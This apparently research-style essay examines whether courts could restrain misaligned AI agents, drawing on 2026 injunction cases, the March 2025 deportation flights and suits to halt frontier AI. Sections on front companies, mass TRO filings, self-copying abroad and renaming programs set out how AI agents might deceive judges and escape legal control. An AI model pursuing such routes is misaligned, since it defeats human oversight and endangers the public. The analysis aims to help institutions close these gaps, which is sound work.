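| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 by holding back.

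A treaty would not solve the problem, because if the AI broke a promise not to overthrow humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead propose small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, which a court could enforce one at a time. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, then after 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking. In this model, rights make peace a stable outcome but don't guarantee it. War is also stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

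The result depends on how long each side expects the trading to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and write that it would generally just increase the number of deals needed, which is too optimistic. Suppose that after each deal there is a fixed chance *p* that trade ends permanently, perhaps because the developer replaces the AI with a newer model. However patient the AI is, it can then expect about 3/*p* units in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06 percent. With one deal a day, the AI would have to expect a chance of being cut off of under about 20 percent a year, and developers now replace their models faster than that. With a hundred deals a day, it could accept a risk of nearly 6 percent a day. An AI that trades quickly therefore has more reason to stay peaceful, provided human customers can keep up.

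### The case against giving an AI rights

An AI with property rights could use them to get rich. This is the most direct objection to such rights for people trying to keep money and computing power away from misaligned agents, and Salib and Goldstein take it seriously. They reply that rights would make little difference to an AI that people can easily control, or to one strong enough to win with almost no losses. They think an AI between these extremes would attack as soon as it could if it had no rights, so granting them would at worst postpone the fight.

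But the postponed fight would be against a richer opponent. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people would do if they fought now. If they could stop the agents now by blocking accounts and shutting down servers, they would be giving up a fight they could win. Rights would also let the agents seek emergency orders in their own name, without a company acting for them, and put up their own money as security.

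Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence, and could require them to log how they use their computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much closer it brought the AI to escaping control, even if nobody had yet been hurt. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the breach while a penalty can still make a difference. The CFTC took 13 months to sue after bZeroX handed its business to the DAO, even though the founders had been open about the handover.

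An AI agent might also avoid a fine by passing its money to a copy of itself, leaving the court to fine an empty account. A fine hurts a company because the company cannot easily abandon its property and start again under a new name. Property rights would not give AI agents much to lose until courts had a way to decide which agents count as the same owner.

Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that people would quickly agree to withdraw AIs' rights if an AI did something frightening. But an AI would know this too, and it would have less reason to count on rights that could be withdrawn so easily, even because of something a different AI had done.

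All of this holds only while courts can enforce their judgments. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI which could easily defeat humanity, and had no use for human labour, would gain nothing by cooperating. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true, partly because even a very capable one might prefer to leave some work to people. Courts would probably still function in a contest with fast agents of roughly human ability, so the proposal has its best chance of working there, although that is also where people have the best chance of managing without it.

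Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies it to lakes, plants and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring an AI from owning property or serving as a company officer. Laws like these make it harder for an AI to go to court in its own name, but they do not stop it from acting through a company with a human director.

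They don't bind other states either. Under the federal rule that Orrick applied, the law of the state where the court sits generally determines whether a party that is neither an individual nor a corporation can sue or be sued. If one state decided to let AIs sue, perhaps to attract their business as Delaware attracts companies, a federal court there might have to let them sue too.

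## Injunctions won against and by AI companies in 2026

An AI that cannot sue in its own name can benefit when a company sues on its behalf. Any company that meets the legal test can get an emergency order, and in 2026 US judges granted them both against AI companies and in their favour. The companies below had human managers, and none of the disputes concerned a misaligned AI, but a company acting as a front for a misaligned AI could use the same arguments.

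### Amazon's order against a shopping agent

In 2025 the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. On Amazon's site, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its site. The Assistant used it anyway, without sending the label that would have let Amazon recognise it as an agent and block it.

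Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, and asked for a preliminary injunction at the same time. Judge Maxine Chesney thought it a close call but granted the injunction about four months later, on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

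Chesney put the order on hold for seven days, and Perplexity appealed the next day. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended the injunction. It therefore bound Perplexity for a day or two at most.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. Smith (2026) reasoned for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that it was the customer who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon's. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it could not itself have violated the act, which punishes "whoever" gains access without permission.

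The court also disagreed with Chesney about irreparable harm, holding that the harms Amazon feared did not justify an injunction. The best-documented loss was the time Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. A company can add up those hours and claim the cost later. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining preliminary injunction* that judges generally do not treat a measurable loss of revenue as irreparable, and staff time is at least as easy to measure.

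Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to Chesney, and the Assistant may shop on Amazon in the meantime.

The ruling is hard to apply to an agent that ignores its user. If an agent placed orders that its user had forbidden, it would be odd to hold that the user had accessed the site. On Smith's reading, the agent could not have accessed it either, in the legal sense. The site's owner would have to blame the developer, which is the argument Amazon lost. Smith acknowledged that there was little or no earlier case law on who is responsible for what AI agents do. An applicant has to show that it will probably win, so unsettled law makes it harder to get an urgent order against a new kind of software.

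### How hiQ kept its access for five years

Amazon may do better with a claim for breach of contract. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and did not limit Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service, as the law firm Pearl Cohen points out.

hiQ Labs eventually lost to that kind of claim. The company copied public profiles from the networking site LinkedIn to predict which employees were about to quit. In May 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop. hiQ sued and persuaded a federal judge in San Francisco that it would probably go out of business without the data. That August, the judge ordered LinkedIn to restore hiQ's access.

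The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in April 2022. Its judges still use a version of the sliding scale that Justice Ginsburg favoured in *Winter*, so an applicant who faces much greater hardship than its opponent needs only to raise serious questions about the law. The court therefore did not need to find that hiQ would probably win. In November 2022 the trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The following month hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

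hiQ had thus had a court-ordered right to the data for about five years before it lost. A company fronting for misaligned agents could hope for something similar if it depended on one supplier and could show that losing that supplier would ruin it. The agents could even set the company up that way on purpose, although judges give less weight to harm that an applicant has brought on itself.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

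Anthropic's contracts with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, did not allow the department to use Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused.

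On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with it. The formal designation came on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

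Anthropic sued in San Francisco in March, arguing that the measures could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). On 26 March, 27 days after the announcement, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. Her opinion, published as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, found that the company was already suffering irreparable harm and that the measures were probably unlawful. The evidence suggested to her that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly disagreeing with it. The government had also given the company no notice or chance to respond, and had skipped steps that Congress required, such as considering milder measures.

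Lin (2026) wrote in the injunction that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The order mainly protected Anthropic's business with everyone else, including contractors whose work for Anthropic had nothing to do with the military.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge one of the designations in another court. It asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to suspend that designation, but the judges refused on 8 April. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

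Both courts have now given final rulings, and they still disagree. On 27 August, Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures challenged in her court. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

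Even on the D.C. Circuit's fast schedule, the judgment came 206 days after the designation. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September, about three weeks before the ruling. If the department met that deadline, a win for Anthropic would have come after Claude had been removed.

The two courts applied different laws, but the breadth of the measures probably mattered too. The D.C. Circuit case was about what the department and its contractors could use in the department's own systems, while Lin was dealing with a ban that reached Anthropic's unrelated customers. The trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

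An agency that wanted to cut off a company run by misaligned agents would find a narrow order about its own systems, with written reasons, easier to defend than a sweeping public ban. The notice requirement is a harder problem, because notice would warn the agents. The Supreme Court has sometimes let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it did in 1981 for orders to close dangerous mines, but the agency would still need to produce evidence of an emergency quickly.

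### xAI and the cost of waiting

Minnesota's governor signed a law on 7 May 2026 against "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic images that show a real person's intimate body parts. The law applies to software developers and website operators that let users create such images, with penalties of up to $500,000. It was due to take effect on 1 August.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which can edit photographs. It sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violated free speech, and asked for a TRO two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In a two-page order, Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, observed that xAI had filed the request nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. Frank took the delay as a sign that the harm was not immediate, and set a hearing for 19 August.

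The judge refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 September, again partly because of the delay. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Days later he declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

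xAI then got what it wanted from a higher court. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in St. Louis, blocked the law while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

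It is therefore unclear how much xAI's delay mattered. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the same appeals court had ruled against a state legislator who waited 16 months to challenge Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. The judges may have found xAI's three-month delay forgivable by comparison, or they may have thought its free speech claim was much stronger than the legislator's.

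Masnick (2026), in *Judge To xAI*, criticised Frank's reasoning on the grounds that people often challenge laws of this kind at the last minute, and that a company facing $500,000 for each use of a feature has an immediate problem whenever it files. Masnick also thought the law was plainly unconstitutional because it covered even people who edited pictures of themselves.

The delay left Minnesota's law in force for 62 days, and Grok had changed in the state before Frank's September ruling, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. In a separate case, xAI challenged a Colorado AI law before it took effect. A judge paused enforcement on 27 April, more than two months before the law's planned start on 30 June, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026).

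| Applicant | What it wanted stopped | First ruling on an emergency order | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Perplexity's shopping agent | Granted after about four months | Cancelled on 4 August; rehearing refused on 10 September |
| Anthropic, in San Francisco | Government-wide ban and one designation | Granted within a month | Made permanent on 27 August |
| Anthropic, in Washington | The other designation | Refused 36 days after the designation | Lost on 25 September |
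| xAI, in Minnesota | Nudification law | Refused after two days | Granted on appeal on 2 October |

A fast AI would have an advantage in seeking an injunction. xAI had a good reason to go to court in May but did not do so until late July. With agents that could read a new law and draft a complaint in minutes, a company's lawyers could be ready to file on the day the governor signed it, and no judge could hold a delay against the company.

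### When the applicant is working for an AI

Suppose a cloud provider suspends a company's account because it suspects the company is a front for misaligned agents. The company's lawyers could ask for a temporary restraining order (TRO) the same afternoon. They would argue that the provider had broken its contract and that the company would lose its customers within days. They could add that the provider loses nothing by serving a customer that pays its bills.

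In a dispute over the website software WordPress, a federal judge has already ordered the developer Automattic to restore the access that the hosting company WP Engine had on 20 September 2024. According to Rijo, the court did not require WP Engine to post security, because returning to the earlier arrangement was unlikely to hurt Automattic. A company fronting for agents would want its case to look just like this one, because an ordinary contract dispute raises none of the new questions that hurt Amazon.

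A similar claim against a bank would be weaker. If the bank has blocked $5 million, the harm is usually financial, and the bank can repay the money later with interest. The company would have to show that it would collapse before then.

The company could copy Anthropic by alleging retaliation if a regulator acted against it. It could prepare by criticising the regulator in public from the start, so that any later action looked like revenge. It would still have to show that the regulator acted because of the criticism and not because of the evidence against the company.

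One day of restored access might be enough for the agents to copy themselves to other servers. A higher court could later cancel the order, but that would not undo the copying. By contrast, Amazon's mistaken injunction against Perplexity did little lasting damage, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it within about a week and Perplexity could carry on.

They could also file many applications, which a person who has to prepare each one by hand could not do. If each judge had a 10 percent chance of granting a weak application, and 20 front companies applied to 20 different judges, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, and the calculation treats the decisions as independent. They would not be, because a provider facing its fifth identical application would tell the judge about the other four.

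### What the judge can demand

Unlike the operators of a botnet, a cloud provider will send lawyers to court. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend an account that threatens security, so a company challenging a suspension might fail to meet the first requirement for an injunction, which is to show that it will probably win the case. But the provider would need to explain its suspicion quickly. If its only evidence was an unusual pattern of network traffic, a judge might find the company's loss of customers more convincing.

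For a TRO without notice, the company must also provide sworn evidence. Because lying under oath is a crime, this would deter a human who knew that the company was a front. But a director whom the agents had deceived could honestly swear that the company sold accounting software and had never broken a rule. The agents could supply matching invoices and customer emails, and the provider could not check them all in two days.

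When the other side is absent, professional rules hold US lawyers to much the same duty of full disclosure that applicants have in English courts. This duty is effective only as far as the lawyers know the truth.

Judges can ask who is behind a company, but the routine disclosure rules reveal little. A corporation in a federal case must name its parent company and any publicly traded company that owns at least 10 percent of its stock. Since 2022, a limited liability company (LLC) has also had to name its members in cases that federal courts can hear only because the parties come from different states, which would include many contract disputes. An ordinary corporation does not have to name individual shareholders, so a careful AI would choose one. In either case, the name on the form could be that of someone the AI had hired.

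A suspicious judge can go much further. In April 2022 Colm Connolly, the chief federal judge in Delaware, ordered LLCs in his cases to name everyone who owned part of them, directly or through other companies. He then called in the owners of several small companies that were suing over patents. Some knew very little about the patents or the lawsuits, and one ran a food truck. They had agreed to own the companies for a small share of the proceeds, while another firm arranged the lawsuits and made the decisions. Connolly fined one owner $200 a day for refusing to attend, and an appeals court upheld the fine in 2024.

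An AI would need people who own a company on paper for someone else, and Connolly exposed such owners by questioning them in person. But his inquiry took more than a year, and he started it because he doubted who controlled the companies. A judge with an afternoon to decide on a TRO would have to be suspicious already to ask such questions. As a precaution, courts could easily require the company's owner to come to the hearing and explain the business without notes or a phone. A stranger paid to sign forms would probably fail this test, though a deceived owner could pass it.

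Rule 65's security requirement is a less reliable safeguard. Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post $1 billion, and she refused. A large sum would stop a poor applicant but not wealthy agents. If the agents used their restored servers to attack a hospital, the cloud provider could claim its own losses from the security, but the hospital could not, because the order did not restrain it.

The judge can often help the company survive without restoring its account. The order could require the provider to preserve all of the company's data while the servers stay off, and to give a court-appointed expert access to the account. If the company really sells accounting software, the expert could let it retrieve its customers' records within a day or two. The agents would get no computing power, and the expert would have time to find out what they had been running.

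## The deportation flights of March 2025 and an order made while planes were in the air

An order is much harder to enforce when the party that must carry it out does not want to. A registry ordered to disable a botnet's domains has no stake in keeping the botnet running, but in March 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered the US government to halt a deportation that it was hurrying to finish. The case, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, did not involve AI, but its records are precise enough to follow the actions of the court and the government hour by hour.

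On 14 March President Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. It covered Venezuelans whom the government considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. Officials had already gathered many of them at a detention centre in south Texas and planned to fly them to a prison in El Salvador. Lawyers for five of the detainees, who all denied belonging to the gang, heard about the plan and sued before the proclamation was public.

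### From the lawsuit to the landings

Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the events of 15 March in *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al.* (2025). The government refused to give details of the flights, so most departure and landing times come from flight-tracking data and press reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | The five detainees sue, then ask for a TRO |
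| About 8:00 a.m. | Boasberg learns that the case is his |
| 9:40 a.m. | He forbids the government to remove the five |
| 10:15 a.m. | Their lawyers ask for a hearing on protecting everyone in the same position |
| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5:00 p.m. | The hearing begins |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns so that the government's lawyer can ask about flights |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes leave Texas |
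| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg gives a spoken order covering the whole group |
| 7:25 p.m. | He issues the written order |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras |
| 12:10 and 12:18 a.m. | The planes land in El Salvador |

Boasberg signed the first order about 100 minutes after he learned of the case, without hearing from the government. Because of it, guards took several of the five plaintiffs off the planes. One of them had been on board for most of an hour. A guard told him that he had "just won the lottery", according to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. J. G. G.* (2025).

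The order for everyone else came eight and a half hours after the lawyers requested it. The government called a hearing premature, asked to wait until Monday and did not answer when the lawyers asked whether it would hold off on deportations in the meantime. At the hearing, its lawyer said he did not know whether any flights were planned. Both planes took off during the time he was given to find out. When Boasberg gave the order aloud, the first plane had been in the air for about 80 minutes. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reports that the planes left after the order, but the court record shows that both left about an hour or more before it.

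Boasberg could have closed this gap by forbidding all removals under the proclamation until the hearing ended, at the same time as he set the hearing, just after 11 a.m. That would have delayed the removals by some hours, and the government had just obeyed a similar order that morning. He didn't know how close the flights were, and the proclamation was still secret. A judge facing a fast opponent will usually know as little, which is a reason to forbid the act first and then hold the hearing.

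### Why a few hours were enough

A US court can order American officials to act abroad, but it has no authority over Salvadoran guards. As long as US officials had custody of the passengers, an order to those officials could protect them, even on a runway in Honduras. After the handover, getting anyone back depended on the Salvadoran government. The deadline for an effective order was therefore the handover, several hours after take-off.

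Undoing the deportations has been very slow. The men spent about four months in the prison, where their lawyers say guards regularly beat them. El Salvador then sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. A court later ordered the US government to facilitate their return. The government appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* reports that two of the appeals judges disagreed about the order at the hearing.

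An AI that copied itself to a server abroad would create a similar but much tighter deadline. If its files came to one terabyte, the copy would take about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit a second, or 13 minutes at ten. Boasberg's quickest order, which came about as fast as anyone could expect of a court on a Saturday morning, would have been in time to interrupt the slower transfer but not the faster one.

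### Whether the government disobeyed

In his spoken order, Boasberg told the government's lawyer that anyone on a plane had to come back to the United States. He left the method to the government, but mentioned turning a plane around or not letting the passengers off. The written order, issued 40 minutes later, referred to the hearing but prohibited only "removing" members of the group under the proclamation.

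The government says it complied. In its account, "removing" people means taking them out of US territory, and both planes had left US airspace before Boasberg gave either order. It argued that the spoken instruction to return planes did not bind it, because only a written order can be an injunction. It also argued that once the planes were abroad, the President was acting under his own constitutional powers, which the court could not restrain.

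Boasberg found probable cause to believe that the government had deliberately disobeyed his order. He wrote that everyone at the hearing had discussed removal as a handover to foreign custody, and that the instruction not to let passengers off would make no sense if crossing the border had already completed the removal. Five days before the flights, government lawyers in another case had argued that being on foreign soil does not complete a removal. Officials never asked him what the order meant, although they had been emailing his staff all day. Two passengers swore that they were among nine people flown back to the United States after El Salvador refused to take them, so a return was physically possible.

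Boasberg's reading fits the hearing much better. But criminal contempt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific and that the violation was wilful. One more sentence in the written order, forbidding any handover to a foreign authority, would have removed most of the government's argument. A judge who writes an order in half an hour will leave such sentences out, and a party that wants to go ahead can exploit the omission.

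### Eighteen months of contempt proceedings

On 7 April 2025, 23 days after the flights, the Supreme Court set aside Boasberg's orders by five to four. The majority held that the detainees should have challenged their removal in Texas, where the government was holding them, and through habeas corpus, the procedure for contesting detention. All nine justices agreed that people facing removal under the Act must first get notice and a chance to go to court. The ruling protected later detainees but not those already in El Salvador.

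Vacating the order did not excuse any earlier disobedience. Under a long-standing rule, a party must obey an order until a court reverses it, even if the order turns out to be mistaken. But Boasberg could no longer use civil contempt to enforce a vacated order, which left only criminal contempt, a slower process.

The judge found probable cause for contempt on 16 April, a month after the flights, and offered to drop the matter if the government took back custody of the men so that they could challenge their removal. Otherwise he would identify who was responsible and ask a government lawyer to prosecute, and he would appoint another lawyer if the government declined (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The government would therefore have the first say over whether to prosecute its own suspected contempt.

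The appeals court threw out the finding in August 2025, though its two majority judges gave different reasons. Boasberg resumed his inquiry in November. The government then said that Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had decided on the transfer after taking legal advice. Boasberg wanted two of the government's lawyers, one of whom had since filed a whistleblower complaint, to testify about whether the violation was wilful. On 12 December the appeals court suspended the hearings.

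On 14 April 2026, a three-judge panel voted two to one to order Boasberg to end his contempt inquiry (Rao, Walker and Childs, 2026, *In re*). Judge Neomi Rao wrote for the majority that he was intruding on government deliberations about national security, and that his order was too unclear to support a conviction because it did not mention custody. Judge Michelle Childs objected that the majority was "cutting fact-finding at the knees" (Bloomberg Law, *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be ‘Abuse’*). The law professor Lederman (2026) argued in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* that senior Justice Department officials had plotted to disable judicial review and that the panel had effectively condoned it.

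The full appeals court cancelled the panel's ruling on 22 June (Eakin, 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*), but it kept the December suspension in place, so Boasberg still could not hear the witnesses (D.C. Circuit, 2026). At the argument on 29 September, 563 days after the flights, many judges seemed sceptical of the government's case, Associated Press reports. They gave no sign of when they would rule. If the court sides with Boasberg, he may question the witnesses he wanted to hear in December 2025.

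### Apple's commission and the second drilling ban

Two other cases, one against a company and one against a government department, suggest that the delay is more general, though a dispute about deportation, national security and a president's powers might be unusually slow.

Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in August 2020 over its App Store rules. In September 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later offered Musk an early trial against OpenAI, ordered Apple to let developers send customers to other ways of paying. Because of appeals, the injunction took full effect only in January 2024. Apple then allowed developers to link to other payment methods, but it showed customers a warning screen and took a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases made through the links, compared with its usual 30 percent. After paying a card company's fees, a developer would save little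 or nothing by using a link.

The injunction had not mentioned commissions, so Apple could say it had complied with the wording. Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had set out to defeat the injunction's purpose. On 30 April 2025 she held the company in civil contempt, forbade any commission on those purchases and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. Apple changed its rules within days. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought the total ban on commissions went too far, and Apple took the case to the Supreme Court.

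*Hornbeck v. Salazar* followed the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010. That May the Interior Department banned new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Hornbeck, a company whose ships serve drilling rigs, sued, and Judge Martin Feldman enjoined the ban on 22 June. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the same day that he would issue another, and did so on 12 July. The new ban applied to rigs based on their equipment instead of the water depth, but it stopped almost exactly the same drilling.

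The department lifted the second ban in October. Feldman held it in contempt the following February and made it pay Hornbeck's legal costs. In November 2012 an appeals court reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one, because Feldman's order had barred the department from enforcing the first ban but not from issuing a second. The department had a respectable defence, since Salazar gave fuller reasons for the second ban, and judges often want that from an agency whose first decision was poorly explained.

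| Case | Order in force | First contempt ruling | What happened to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J.G.G. v. Trump* | 15 March 2025 | After 32 days (probable cause only) | Thrown out; later inquiry still suspended in September 2026 |
| *Epic v. Apple* | January 2024 | After 15 months | Upheld in December 2025; taken to the Supreme Court |
| *Hornbeck v. Salazar* | 22 June 2010 | After seven months | Reversed in November 2012 |

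Slow contempt proceedings can still stop continuing conduct, as Apple's case shows, but they do very little about an act that is already complete. Apple was still charging the commission when Gonzalez Rogers ruled, so she could stop it, and the appeals court refused to suspend her order while Apple appealed. Feldman's ruling came almost four months after the second ban had ended, and Boasberg's came a month after the handover, so neither judge could prevent anything by then.

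### When the party would rather not comply

A company fronting for misaligned agents could copy Salazar's method much faster. If a judge forbade it to run one trading program, the agents could write a near copy overnight, under another name and for another company. The applicant would then have to persuade the judge that the old order covered the new program. A judge could try to forbid anything with the same effect, but Rule 65 requires reasonable detail, and the appeals judges in the drilling case read the order narrowly.

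When a party is reluctant to comply, a judge can order someone else to act, as in the botnet cases. A contract airline flew the deportation planes, and Boasberg's order reached it only through the government. An order sent directly to the airline might have worked, but the court could not have relied on it to turn back, because it had armed federal guards on board and a valuable government contract.

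A judge can also require information at a fixed hour from someone who has it. After the flights, Boasberg asked the government five basic questions, including when the planes took off and when the passengers left US custody. The government repeatedly missed deadlines, then claimed that the answers were state secrets. In an AI case, a judge could require a cloud provider to report every hour which of the customer's machines were running, so the judge would not have to depend on a lawyer whose client had told him nothing.

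Contempt proceedings against an AI's front company might move faster than those in *J.G.G.* Much of the delay in that case came from judges' reluctance to investigate a president's advisers, and a front company selling accounting software could not claim state secrets or authority over foreign policy. The executive branch, which controls the marshals and most prosecutors, would also be more likely to help enforce an order against such a company than one against itself.

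Courts might also find nobody left to punish. Apple and the Interior Department were certain to still exist when the contempt ruling came, with money to pay and officials to question. Misaligned agents could abandon their company within a day, whether or not the threat of contempt influenced them. The officials on 15 March could have kept the passengers on the planes, but a human director who wanted to obey the court might be unable to make the agents stop.

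## Requests that courts halt the development of frontier AI

Contempt proceedings do little about an act that is already complete, so some plaintiffs are asking for orders before any disaster begins. In two pending cases, they ask judges to stop companies from building new frontier AI models, the most capable kind. The defendants have names, offices and lawyers, so an order would be easier to enforce than one against a botnet. But it would be much harder to win, because the disaster the plaintiffs fear most has not happened and may never happen.

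### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Several rely on Florida's consumer-protection law, and others allege negligence and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data.

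OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions under a federal children's privacy law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida replied that it had brought only state-law claims. By 10 September the federal court had sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The two sides had spent much of the case's first 101 days disputing which court should hear it.

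On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would forbid OpenAI to develop new models without independent safety guardrails. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of young children's data and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting how safe the product is. Florida objects to the chatbot's use of the first person as well.

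Much of the evidence for the first request is newer than the lawsuit. The motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. OpenAI did not know about some of these incidents when they happened, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). The motion also relies on an Axios report, published two days earlier, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

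OpenAI replied publicly that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, places the pause after Florida's filing. But on the day of the motion, Walker and Lotz described the pause as already announced, so the motion probably did not cause it. The motion was still pending on 13 November, 46 days after Uthmeier filed it, and no ruling or hearing date had become public by early December.

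### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely on public nuisance law and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices.

According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint lists five practices as unlawful. Two concern development: building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and letting AI systems improve themselves recursively. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

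Accounts differ on what order the advocacy groups want. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes a ban on developing or deploying new models, while Reuters describes a ban on further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) adds that the halt would last until the companies could address the risks. The wording would matter because a ban on all further development could also stop a company from repairing a model that people already use.

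The nonprofits' evidence consists of recent hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings. Meta declined to comment, and none of the defendants had filed a response by 13 November. By early December, no ruling, hearing date or separate request for a preliminary injunction had become public. Without such a request, the case would move at the speed of an ordinary lawsuit.

### Who can sue, and what law the companies have broken

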